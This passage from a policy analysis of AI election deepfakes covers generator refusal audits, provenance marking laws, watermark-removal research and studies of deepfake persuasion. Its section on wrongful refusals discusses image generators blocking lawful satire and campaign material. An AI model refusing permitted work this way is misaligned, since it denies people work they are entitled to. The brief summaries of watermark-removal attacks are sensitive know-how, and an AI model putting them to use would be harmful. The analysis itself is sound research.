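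In 2024, NewsGuard found a 10% rate for an earlier OpenAI model. The two tests used different prompts, so the 10% and 80% rates aren't directly comparable. But an increase is what one would expect after OpenAI decided to allow depictions of public figures again.

### Wrongful refusals

None of these audits measure how much lawful speech the safeguards block. The testers sent the kind of requests they thought a generator should refuse, so a tool that refused everything would get a perfect score. The Tow Center's protest pictures come closest to an exception, because a picture of a public figure at a protest may be satire, an illustration or a lie. Someone worried about over-blocking could therefore see ChatGPT's refusal to depict about half the people as a bad result.

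Refusals could block plenty of lawful material. By September 4, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified at least 164 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI, with just under $80 million spent on them. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) put the number at more than 200 by late October. Both counts include harmless visual effects as well as some deepfakes. Spending on the first 164 averaged nearly $500,000 per advertisement, so most of the sponsors could probably have hired a human editor if a generator had refused them, while an amateur satirist usually couldn't afford one.

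Two examples from Texas show how hard the sorting would be. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Senator John Cornyn posted an AI video portraying a rival, Representative Wesley Hunt, as a show dog, and didn't disclose that it was AI-made. Nobody would take it for a recording. Other videos showed the Senate candidate James Talarico reading his own social media posts aloud. PolitiFact found that the posts were real but the readings weren't. A filter that checked the accuracy of the words would allow the Talarico videos, while one that blocked candidates' faces would stop them and the show dog video too.

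OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging avoids such judgments by excluding honest campaign videos along with dishonest ones. Under the company's less restrictive cartoon rule, a columnist can still get a picture mocking a conspiracy theory about ballots, but a filmmaker who needs a realistic picture can't.

A better audit would pair each deceptive request with a similar lawful one and report both error rates. It would need many more prompts than existing tests. If a generator wrongly refused 2 of 40 lawful requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. In the earlier example with $200 of harm per deepfake, the filter is worth having only if that rate is below about 3.5%, so 40 lawful requests would be too few to show whether it is. Companies could run a large test cheaply on their own records. OpenAI and Anthropic already count some refusals to discuss politics as failures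 in their tests for political bias, but those tests concern text, and Anthropic doesn't offer image, video or voice generation.

### Where a refused deceiver can go

A refusal prevents a deepfake only if the user gives up. NewsGuard's 2024 figures give a rough idea of how often a refused user could succeed elsewhere. DALL·E produced only 2 of the 20 images and Grok produced 16, so Grok produced at least 14 of the 18 that DALL·E didn't. A deceiver whom OpenAI turned away could usually have got the image from another well-known service, without knowing anything about open-weight models.

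Nobody has published a good count of which tools people use for real election deepfakes, but the tool is known in a few cases. The New Hampshire robocall was made with ElevenLabs. In June 2026 Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, posted an image of what looked like a female version of Talarico, and Gemini identified most or all of it as made with Google's AI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found people using Midjourney for election disinformation in 2024.

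These are all hosted services, but open-weight models aren't necessarily rare in election deepfakes. Investigators can name a tool when its developer marks the output, keeps records or publishes what users make, so most fakes made with open-weight models fall into the large group whose origin is unknown.

A duty to refuse also doesn't cover ordinary editing. In PolitiFact's review of the 2024 election, much of the misleading viral media consisted of "cheap fakes", genuine recordings deceptively edited without AI. In *Election Deepfakes* (2023), Davis, Chang and colleagues argued that the law should treat a deceptive picture the same way whether it was made by AI or by someone skilled with photo software. That principle works well for laws on creators and distributors, but a refusal duty can't follow it because, by definition, the duty applies to particular tools. Davis and colleagues also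 predicted that open-source generators might become an easy alternative to the mainstream ones.

People whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed in Taiwan and India described others using AI to reword the same message many times so that it seemed to come from different writers, to translate propaganda, and to avoid detection. Image and voice filters have no effect on these uses.

A negligence lawsuit against a developer could also fail because creators can switch services. The developer would argue that its missing filter made no difference, since the creator would have used another generator. That argument weakens as more generators comply with a duty, which is a reason to prefer one modest rule for every hosted service over suing companies one at a time.

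### What reasonable care could require now

The evidence supports a narrow duty better than a broad one. A hosted image generator can avoid producing realistic pictures of ballot fraud and fake official documents about voting, since OpenAI's now does so in most or all of the Brennan Center's tests. The user still gets an illustration, so the burden on lawful speech is fairly small. A court could expect a company to apply its policy to every version of its product, because a safeguard that exists only in the slower version protects few people. Voice services could verify consent, or at least block the voices of senior officials when the text gives voting instructions.

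Other companies' inaction would be a poor defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most tugs had none. Courts still cite the case for the principle that a whole industry can be careless. A plaintiff could similarly use OpenAI's cartoons as proof that a precaution is available and affordable.

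A duty to refuse all realistic pictures of candidates would be much harder to justify. ChatGPT's low failure rate in 2024 suggests that a company could comply for the most famous politicians, but nobody knows how much lawful work the refusals would block. A legislature that imposed even the narrow duty would face the constitutional limits on mandated refusals.

### Why some companies refuse more than others

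Differences in the law can't explain much of the variation in what these generators refuse, because OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all offer them in the same country under the same unsettled liability rules. OpenAI also loosened its rules on real people in 2025, although no court had ruled that this was legally safe.

OpenAI's concern for its reputation fits the timing better. Norden's group contacted the major AI companies in August 2026, on the day it published its findings, and OpenAI announced its cartoon rule ten weeks later. But the midterms were two weeks away by then, and eight states sued OpenAI that month over its safety claims, so the company had several reasons to act. Google and Meta received the same criticism, but their generators became more permissive. xAI has marketed Grok as a tool that answers questions other tools won't, so it might even lose customers if Grok became known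 for refusing.

Technology companies also face political pressure in both directions. In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, urged them to do more against deceptive election material. But as Bernard points out, critics on the right accuse AI companies of building models biased against conservatives, which makes any election safeguard a risk for the company that adopts it. A filter that blocked one party's advertisements slightly more often than the other's would be an obvious target, even if the difference was accidental.

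xAI's change to Grok in Minnesota suggests that specific legal penalties may have more effect. No American state has tried a comparable penalty for generators that make election deepfakes, so it is unknown whether xAI would respond to one by blocking false voting notices or by blocking all images of politicians.

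## Provenance marks: the legal duties and how well the marks survive

Marking AI-generated pictures is the easiest upstream duty to justify because it doesn't require a generator to refuse requests, which can block satirists as well as deceivers. Both can still make their pictures, and anyone who checks the file can learn that AI made them. The European Union, California, China and India have all adopted marking duties. But a mark helps a voter only if it is still in the file when she sees the picture and the platform displays a label.

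### Signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. When a generator finishes a picture, its software writes a short statement that identifies the tool and records that it used AI. The software then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and adds it to the statement. It signs the statement with the company's secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the company's public key, and can recompute the hash to check that the picture hasn't changed.

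Such a statement is very hard to forge, but an app can save a new copy of the picture without it, and nothing in that copy will show that the statement ever existed. A valid signature also doesn't make a picture truthful. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that C2PA supplies "provenance signals, not proof of authenticity". For example, a genuine photo of a locked polling place can carry a valid signature and still have a false caption.

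An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. Google's version, SynthID, uses one neural network to make tiny changes across the picture and another trained to recognize them even after someone crops or compresses the file. The detector produces a score, and Google decides how high it must be to count as a match. Raising that threshold reduces false matches but misses more real watermarks. Google has been working on SynthID with other companies, including OpenAI and ElevenLabs, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

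In fingerprinting, the company computes a compact summary of each file its generator produces and keeps the summaries in a database. When somebody submits a suspicious clip, the company summarizes it in the same way and looks for a close match. Nobody can strip out the fingerprint, because it isn't stored in the file, but a heavily edited copy may no longer match, and only people with access to the database can check for a match. If the database also records accounts, a match can identify the user.

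### What a viewer can infer from a mark

A watermark detector can miss a watermark or find one that isn't there, and how much each mistake matters depends on how many files carry a watermark. Suppose people upload 1,000,000 pictures to a platform, 100,000 of them AI-made, and the detector finds 90% of the watermarks present. Its false-positive rate is the share of unwatermarked pictures that it identifies as watermarked.

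| AI-made pictures that still carry a watermark | False-positive rate | Chance a picture is AI-made if the detector finds a watermark | Chance it is AI-made if the detector finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 89% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 99% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 1% | 52% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 91% | 9.2% |

In the third row, 10,000 pictures carry a watermark and the detector finds it in 9,000 of them. It also wrongly reports a watermark in 9,900 of the other 990,000 pictures, and 9,000 of those 9,900 are genuine. Nearly half of the 18,900 pictures it flags are therefore genuine.

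A lower false-positive rate makes a positive result much more reliable but hardly changes what a viewer can infer from a negative one. The value of a negative result depends on the share of AI-made pictures that still carry a watermark. If 10% do, a negative result lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only slightly, from 10% to 9.2%.

Even the 3% figure would mislead someone looking at a suspicious clip of a candidate, because deceivers are more likely than others to choose a tool that adds no mark or to remove the mark. If a viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the clip is fake, and only 20% of deceivers' fakes still have a mark that the platform can detect, then finding no mark should lower that chance only to 44%.

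At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the platform would still label 900 genuine pictures as AI-made, and one of them could be a real photo of a candidate taking a bribe. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when their own work is mistakenly given an AI label. YouTube now lets creators remove labels from its internal detection system, but not those based on more reliable signals, which seems a sensible distinction.

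### A duty that several companies have to share

The developer is usually in the best position to embed a mark. The deployer has to keep it when its app resizes or exports the file. The distributor has to look for it, read it and show the viewer a label. If any of them fails, the viewer learns nothing from the mark.

Suppose a developer marks 95% of its output, apps preserve 80% of those marks, and platforms display a label for 60% of the marked files they receive. Viewers then see a label on about 46% of the files. That figure would rise only to 48% if the developer marked all its output, but to 76% if platforms labelled every marked file they received. A developer that spends money on better marks may accomplish very little, and it can't make platforms cooperate.

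The companies also need to agree on a format. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, reports in *AI disclosure on social media* that Meta's generator recorded AI use in a standard metadata field. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognized some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube recognized none, apparently because they did not check that field.

### The European Union

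Article 50 of the AI Act places the main duty on the "provider", the company that puts a generator on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be the original developer or a company that builds an app on someone else's model. The generator's output must carry a mark that software can read, and people must have a way to check for it. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that it is artificial, though satire and art can carry a less intrusive notice.

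These duties began on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, delayed only the marking duty, and only for generators already on the market by August 2. Their providers had until December 2 to comply, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The marking duty now covers both old and new generators.

The European Commission's accompanying *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is voluntary. It asks companies to mark images, audio and video with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is good enough. Fingerprinting is optional. Signatories must offer the public a free way to detect their marks or publish a standard that others can use to do so. According to IPTC (2026), they must also make their detectors work together by February 2, 2027, so that a fact-checker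 doesn't have to try each company's tool in turn.

By November 18, 103 organizations had signed the section for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). The Commission's list doesn't include xAI, Midjourney or ElevenLabs, which must still obey Article 50 but have to show regulators in some other way that their marks are adequate. Companies that haven't signed may still mark their output, as ElevenLabs's work with Google on SynthID suggests.

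### California

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. They must also let users add a visible label and offer a free detection tool. The law was due to take effect in January 2026, but AB 853 postponed it to August 2, 2026, and added duties for other companies:

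- From January 1, 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and let users see it. They may not knowingly strip it out.
- From the same date, sites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly host a generator that doesn't add the required hidden disclosure.
- From January 1, 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders must let people record in the file which device captured it and when.

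California therefore gives separate duties to several of the companies that handle a file, and does so more clearly than any of the other laws. The timing was unfortunate for the 2026 midterms, because the duty on generators began three months before the vote and the duty on platforms begins two months after it.

The duty on platforms may also be easier to defend in court than California's other platform law, AB 2655, because a company can read a mark without judging whether a clip is deceptive. A court might still find that Section 230 overrides the duty.

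The duty on cameras requires marks on genuine recordings instead of fakes. In *How Relevant is the Turing Test in the Age of Sophisbots?*, Boneh, Grotto and colleagues (2019) expected that cameras that sign everything they record would face practical problems with distributing keys and keeping signatures valid after ordinary edits. They also pointed out that a signature shows only that the camera recorded something, which could be a screen playing a fake. If such signatures became common, viewers might start to doubt true footage from a voter's older phone that can't sign its recordings.

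### China and India

China's labeling measures have applied since September 1, 2025. AI generation services must add metadata naming their provider, and a visible or audible label where the output could confuse people. Platforms must check the metadata and label a post as AI-made if the metadata identifies it as such, possibly AI-made if only the user says so, and suspected AI-made if the platform finds only traces of AI. The three labels show viewers how strong the evidence is, which a single "AI" label can't do.

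A company may give a Chinese user a file without the visible label if the user asks for it and first accepts responsibility for labeling. The company must keep a record for at least six months. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter or forge a label.

India's rules that gave platforms three hours to obey removal orders also introduced marking duties on February 20, 2026. Services that generate media must label it prominently and, where feasible, add permanent metadata with an identifier that points back to the service. They may not let users remove the label or the metadata. Large social networks must ask users whether a post is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the post if it is synthetic.

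| Rules | Generators | Platforms | Start date | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 50 | Mark output and make the mark detectable | No duty under the Act; the largest have risk duties under the DSA | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026, for marking by older generators | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California: SB 942 and AB 853 | Hidden disclosure, optional visible label, free detection tool | Find and show provenance data; don't knowingly strip it | Generators August 2, 2026; platforms January 1, 2027; device makers January 1, 2028 | $5,000 per violation, for each day |
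| China | Metadata, and a visible or audible label where output could confuse | Check metadata and label posts by strength of evidence | September 1, 2025 | Penalties under existing internet laws |
| India | Prominent label and, where feasible, permanent metadata | Large networks ask users, check and label | February 20, 2026 | Loss of immunity for users' posts |

### Who answers for a missing mark

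The AI Act allows fines against a provider whose generator never added a mark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that marks should withstand both common alterations and deliberate attacks, but only as far as current technology allows. A company has therefore probably not broken the law if a skilled attacker defeats its up-to-date watermark.

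Private people have no duty to label under the Act. The European Commission gives the example of individuals making deepfakes "in their personal capacity" and spreading them on social media. A private person who strips the mark from a fake of a candidate and posts it would not break Article 50, but may break the generator's terms of service, which the code requires signatories to tighten. Someone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional, so many influencers would have to disclose. In the New Hampshire case, Kramer would probably have had to disclose that the voice was artificial, since he was a paid consultant who decided how to use it.

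If a campaign hires an advertising agency and leaves the use of AI entirely to the agency, the disclosure duty falls on the agency rather than the campaign. This gives campaigns a small incentive not to ask how an advertisement was made.

Platforms are best placed to make provenance marks useful, but those that only carry other people's content are not liable under the AI Act, the EU's main law on marking. The European Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks. If a platform strips them, regulators would have to rely mainly on the risk duties in the Digital Services Act, which bind only the largest platforms and don't strictly require labels.

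California will be stricter with platforms from January. A developer that licenses its generator to another company must also require by contract that the licensee keep the hidden disclosure working. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled it, the developer must revoke the license within 96 hours. The law rarely spells out how developer and deployer should divide the work, as it does here, but revocation depends on the developer finding out. An ordinary user who removes a mark faces no penalty under either California law.

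These penalties don't compensate candidates, because the EU's fines go to the state and, in California, only public lawyers such as the attorney general can sue.

### What happened when testers posted marked files

Several groups have posted AI-made files to see whether platforms label them. In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried C2PA metadata, and uploaded it to eight platforms. None kept the metadata or let users see it, and only YouTube gave any indication that the video was AI-made.

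The same month, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that 169 of 516 posts across five platforms received a correct label. Pinterest did best with images, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a repeat test in March 2026 with more than 200 files. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled just 15 of 105 images. Whether a file was labeled depended partly on the device used to upload it.

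*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest test, which used more generators. On September 21, 2026, the team uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools and waited 24 hours. Instagram labeled 14 of the files, TikTok 10 and X 7. YouTube, where the team posted only the eight videos, labeled 5. In total, the platforms labeled 36 of 59 uploads. Two files, from the video company Luma, had only a visible watermark. Without them, the platforms labeled 34 of 52 uploads, so they missed about a third of the uploads with a machine-readable mark. Every platform labeled Gemini's files, but TikTok and YouTube missed OpenAI's.

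Instagram looks much better than it did in March, but the two tests used different files, and 17 uploads from one account on one day are a small sample. The apparent improvement is still encouraging, and the start of the EU's duties in August may have contributed to it.

All of these tests favor the platforms, because the testers wanted the marks to work. Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched other people's posts for terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump", checked a sample of 400 by hand, and judged 43 to be deepfakes by the EU's definition. Only 14 of the 43 carried a platform's label. With so few posts, the true share of deepfakes labeled in such searches could be from about 20% to 47%. The deepfakes whose views they could count had a median of 160,000 views.

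Some of the unlabeled deepfakes may never have had a mark, so the low rate may not be entirely the platforms' fault. The researchers may also have missed the most convincing fakes, since they counted a post only when they saw clear signs of AI. Some labels are also hard to find. In the researchers' larger collection of posts, 40% of Instagram's AI labels appeared only in the post's description, which takes a tap or two to open.

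### How often marks survive

Metadata often doesn't survive an ordinary upload. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone, though those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools look for, including SynthID, mostly remained. TikTok was the only platform that consistently put its own AI label into the downloaded file, where another platform could read it. A fake downloaded from any of the others and reposted elsewhere may have no readable metadata, even if the first platform had labeled it.

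Watermarks can survive much rougher handling. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez et al., 2023) tested a watermark built into the image model. The detector still identified more than 90% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their area, with a false-positive rate below one in a million. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one picture in the earlier example, instead of thousands.

Someone who sets out to remove a watermark can often do so. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that removed a watermark from 93–99% of pictures. That watermark resists most alterations, and older attacks had removed it from at most 3%. In a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the winning team removed 95.7% of the watermarks with little loss of picture quality. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2025 that another research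 tool had removed SynthID from 79% of test images, a figure that Google disputed.

These results come from experts working on test images, and companies have improved their watermarks since. Most people who post AI pictures will never try to remove the watermark. But someone trying to deceive voters needs only one clip to succeed, and can use the company's own public detector to check that the watermark is gone before posting. The EU and California require these free detection tools, which also help fact-checkers.

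Provenance marks are even harder to rely on in audio. A phone call carries no metadata, and the phone network compresses voices heavily. Even if the watermark in the New Hampshire recording had survived, the voters' phones could not have read it. A carrier could in principle scan calls for watermarks, but only by analyzing the sound of private conversations. None of the four sets of rules requires this.

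### Whether the duty is worth having

The strongest reason to require marks is that they are cheap and block almost nothing. Suppose marking costs a tenth of a cent per file. The developer in the earlier example would pay $1,000 for its million requests, and the 999,000 lawful users would still get their pictures. If each deepfake does $200 of harm, preventing five would cover that cost, while the filter in that example had to prevent about 750 to cover its full burden. The objection that the state is compelling speech is also weaker against a hidden mark than against a visible label.

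Marks probably help most when an honest creator's work is shared without its original context. If Kohls's Harris video had carried a mark and X had displayed it, the people who saw Musk's unlabeled post would at least have known that AI was involved. Marks can also help journalists confirm where a picture came from, as when Gemini detected the use of Google's AI in Governor Abbott's image of Talarico.

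Provenance marks do much less against someone who plans ahead, who can use an open-weight model and skip the step that adds the mark. According to the EU's code, a signing key may be impossible to protect on a user's own computer. The AI Act covers complete open-source generators but not models released on their own. The European Commission only encourages developers of those models to build in a mark. A watermark built into the model is harder to skip, though a user can weaken it by retraining the model.

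Marking could even help deceivers. In the table above, when the share of AI-made pictures with a surviving watermark rises from 10% to 80%, the chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made falls from 9.2% to 3.0%. Viewers would be right to trust unmarked pictures more on average, and a deceiver who avoids the mark would benefit. Boneh and colleagues warned about this in 2019, citing research on how warnings on some stories affect belief in the rest. Measuring how strongly voters react to labels requires experiments.

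Marks can also endanger people who need to stay anonymous. Boneh and colleagues worried that provenance systems would help governments identify dissidents and minorities. If a dissident used AI to disguise her face in a video, a mark that led to her account could put her in prison. The European Commission says the mark under EU rules focuses on how someone made the content, "not on who created" it, and that companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose. In China, by contrast, a company may hold both the number in a file's metadata and the customer's details.

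Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues wanted marks that would trace a deepfake to a user, but because of that protection, an EU mark is not supposed to do so. It can identify the generator, and investigators would then need a lawful way to ask the company for its records, as they did with the phone companies in New Hampshire. This seems better than putting the user's name in the file, where anyone who downloads it could read the name, because a court can refuse a request for records.

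Boneh and colleagues also made an early suggestion that a legislature could encourage developers to add signatures by holding those who don't "liable for works created using their software", and that app stores could refuse to carry tools that don't add them. They accepted that such tools would remain available elsewhere, but thought these obstacles would deter casual users.

The proposal avoids the problem of measuring harm because the threatened damages only have to exceed the small cost of signing. A solvent developer would sign whether a deepfake did $200 of harm or $1,000. But a developer that signed would owe nothing and have no financial reason to add a filter. One that didn't sign could owe damages even where a signature would have changed nothing, as with a voice on the telephone. A modest fixed fine, like California's, gives solvent companies nearly the same incentive to sign without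 making them liable for harm that a signature wouldn't have prevented.

California's rule for sites that host models resembles the suggestion about app stores, and it covers open-weight generators that a duty on hosted services would miss. But it applies only when a site knowingly hosts a generator that does not add the required marks, so a site with thousands of models has a reason not to test them.

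## Experiments and incident counts on the harm done

So far, every calculation of whether a filter or a mark is worth its cost has used an invented figure for the harm an election deepfake does. Researchers have tried to measure this harm by showing people fakes and asking what they believe, and by counting the deepfakes that appear during elections. Both methods suggest that the typical election deepfake does little harm, but they provide much less information about exceptional ones.

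### What people believe after seeing a deepfake

The best-known experiment is in Barari, Lucas and Munger's *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025). They worked with professionals to make fake videos of Senator Elizabeth Warren in invented scandals, and put them in an imitation news feed. In a representative sample of 5,750 Americans, some people saw a fake video, while others got the same false story as a headline or an audio clip. Up to half of those who saw a video believed it, but the headline and the audio clip were about as convincing. The video didn't make people dislike Warren any more than the other versions did.

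If that result holds generally, a developer that has to pay for all the harm from a deepfake pays too much. Someone whose request for a deepfake video is blocked can still write a false headline, so blocking the request prevents only the extra harm the video would have done.

The team made its fakes around 2020, and generators have improved a lot since. According to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, a newer study at Utah Valley University found that deepfakes changed opinions as much as real recordings did, and that viewers rated them equally or more credible. This is roughly what one would expect from better generators. But the study compared deepfakes with real recordings, which doesn't show whether a false headline would have worked just as well.

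People may also believe a scandal without changing their vote. In a Dutch experiment with 278 people, Dobber and colleagues (2021) showed some participants a deepfake of a Christian Democrat making a joke about the crucifixion. Those participants liked the politician less than others did, but they liked his party about as much. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) combined 59 experiments with about 34,000 people and found that seeing an ordinary political advertisement changed vote choice by an average of only 0.7 percentage points.

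A deepfake might have a larger effect than an ordinary advertisement, since it can show a scandal that never happened. But if its effect is about as small as an advertisement's, these experiments could easily miss it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in a close race, a researcher would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups. With 5,750 people split evenly, the researcher could reliably detect only changes of about 3.7 points or more, and many elections are closer than that.

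The experiments are artificial in other ways. Participants see one clip once, in a survey, and nobody they trust has sent it to them. In a real campaign, seeing the clip repeatedly could make it more persuasive, and hearing the candidate deny it could make it less so.

### Whether people can tell synthetic speech and video from real

On average, people are only slightly better than chance at telling deepfakes from real material. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 studies with about 86,000 participants in total, who were right 55.5% of the time. They did somewhat better with speech (62%) than with video (57%). Participants in such studies usually know that some of the material is fake, so a voter who isn't looking for fakes would probably do worse.

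Voice cloning can now imitate a particular person convincingly. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to belong to the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a cloned voice as AI-made only about 60% of the time.

A more recent experiment had an even worse result. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark every part that sounded artificial in 20 recordings. Five recordings were real, five were entirely synthetic and ten were a mixture. Listeners detected the fully synthetic speech at a rate below chance.

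The scoring probably accounts for some of this. The researchers divided each recording into fifth-of-a-second windows and counted every unmarked synthetic window as a miss. A listener who correctly suspected a recording but marked only its few strangest words would get a low score. The listeners also rated the synthetic voices differently from the real ones on qualities such as expressiveness, so they apparently noticed a difference without recognizing what it was.

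These were strangers' voices, and voters may do better with a president they have heard for years, as the three individual plaintiffs in New Hampshire did. Few people know what a candidate for county clerk sounds like, so local candidates may be easier to impersonate.

### Labels on fakes, and on everything else

Since people often can't recognize a deepfake, many of the laws rely on a label to tell them. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested how well this works in three experiments with about 175 to 275 people each. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some first read a warning that the video was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence but didn't eliminate it. Even people who believed the warning often judged the person guilty.

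The Express Tribune (2026) reported a similar view from the researcher Schiff, who said disclaimers don't seem to stop false advertisements from persuading voters. This is a problem for laws that rely on labels, because a labeled advertisement can comply with the law and still do harm.

Labels can also reduce belief in things that are true. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether AI or a human had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. An honest campaign that uses AI to translate a speech might therefore lose some credibility by disclosing it, which gives campaigns a reason to avoid the label.

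Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found the best evidence that labeling some items makes the rest seem more credible. In one of their experiments, people who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, people were willing to share 16.1% of those, but 36.2% of the false headlines without one. The increase disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

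Platforms miss many marked files, and deceivers can avoid marks, so unlabeled deepfakes may well benefit in the same way. But these were text headlines with fact-checkers' warnings, and a label that says only "made with AI" may have a weaker effect. The result offers some support for California's duty on camera makers, since signatures on genuine recordings would work somewhat like the "verified" marks.

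However, a mark of authenticity can make people less careful. Some of Erscoi and Kinnunen's listeners saw a label saying the recording came from a trusted source. The label had no overall effect on their accuracy, but they spent about 32 seconds less on each recording. The finding is plausible but tentative, because the study had only 47 participants.

### The liar's dividend

A politician caught on a real recording can claim that it is a deepfake, and the benefit he gets from doing so is known as the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals, and some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story false. This raised support for him more than apologizing or saying nothing did, and it worked among voters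 of different parties. It worked mainly against written reports and was largely ineffective against video.

That is reassuring, but it may not last. The lie that a real video is fake fails only as long as people think video is hard to fake, and they now have less reason to think so. Partisans already doubt inconvenient recordings. When Barari and colleagues asked people to sort real videos from deepfakes, 58% of Republicans but only 22% of Democrats accepted a genuine recording of Barack Obama telling Russia's president that he would have more flexibility after his election. The parties showed no comparable gap in recognizing the deepfakes.

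This harm is hard to fit into any scheme of liability. It comes from people knowing that deepfakes exist, so no plaintiff could trace it to a particular clip, model or platform. The politician who lies about the recording is most directly to blame, but laws against election deepfakes don't cover him because he hasn't made or shared one.

### Deepfakes counted in the 2024 elections

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined all 78 cases in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reported that 39 of the cases involved no intent to deceive. For example, a California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and an Arizona news outlet made deepfakes to show readers how easy it was. Of 22 cases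 in which candidates or their supporters used AI to campaign, 19 seemed intended to improve the campaign's material rather than to mislead.

Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. One of the items in fact used a hired actor and no AI. Cheap fakes appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in one list of misinformation about the US election, and more than 20 times as often in Bangladesh.

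In the New Hampshire case, the magician said the audio took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. A human impersonator could have recorded the same script, probably for a few hundred dollars, which a political consultant could easily afford. But Kramer would have had to find an impersonator and tell him what to say, and the impersonator could have refused or called the police. Software that never refuses removes that risk, so AI may help deceivers more than the difference in cost suggests.

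Researchers give two explanations for why deceptive deepfakes were so scarce. Kapoor and Narayanan think the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply. In their view, people accept false stories that suit their existing views, even when the fake is crude, and are hard to convince of anything else. Daepp and colleagues, who interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, put more weight on creators' fear of legal trouble and damaged reputations.

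If deepfakes are rare because they don't persuade anyone new, legislators can mostly leave them alone. If they are rare because creators might have to answer for what they make, the existing rules are partly responsible for the low numbers, and repealing them could lead to more deepfakes. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but incident counts can't show how much each contributes.

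The interviews in Taiwan also suggest that counting deceptive clips may miss much of the problem. Fact-checkers and officials there worried about propagandists making an opinion look more widespread than it was, and saw deception as only one part of this.

Incident databases also depend on somebody noticing the fake and a journalist writing about it. They will miss clips shared in private messages, many fakes in small local races, and any fake convincing enough to go undetected. They also count a joke the same as a robocall to thousands of voters. Another list, from the German Marshall Fund, had 133 entries for the 2024 elections, though it covered a longer period.

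### The 2026 midterms

Political advertising that used AI grew quickly during 2026. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had found 33 advertisements made or enhanced with AI, 20 of them first aired since the start of April (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). By mid-October it had found 220, on which sponsors had spent at least $137 million (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). After the election, Deck (2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*) put total spending at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That implies only about $60,000 in 2024, so the trackers may have missed a good deal that year.

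In September, 69% of the AI advertisements that the Wesleyan Media Project had identified carried no disclaimer. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the figure for AI campaign videos was above 70% in October. The true share is probably higher, because Wesleyan finds these advertisements partly by searching for disclaimers.

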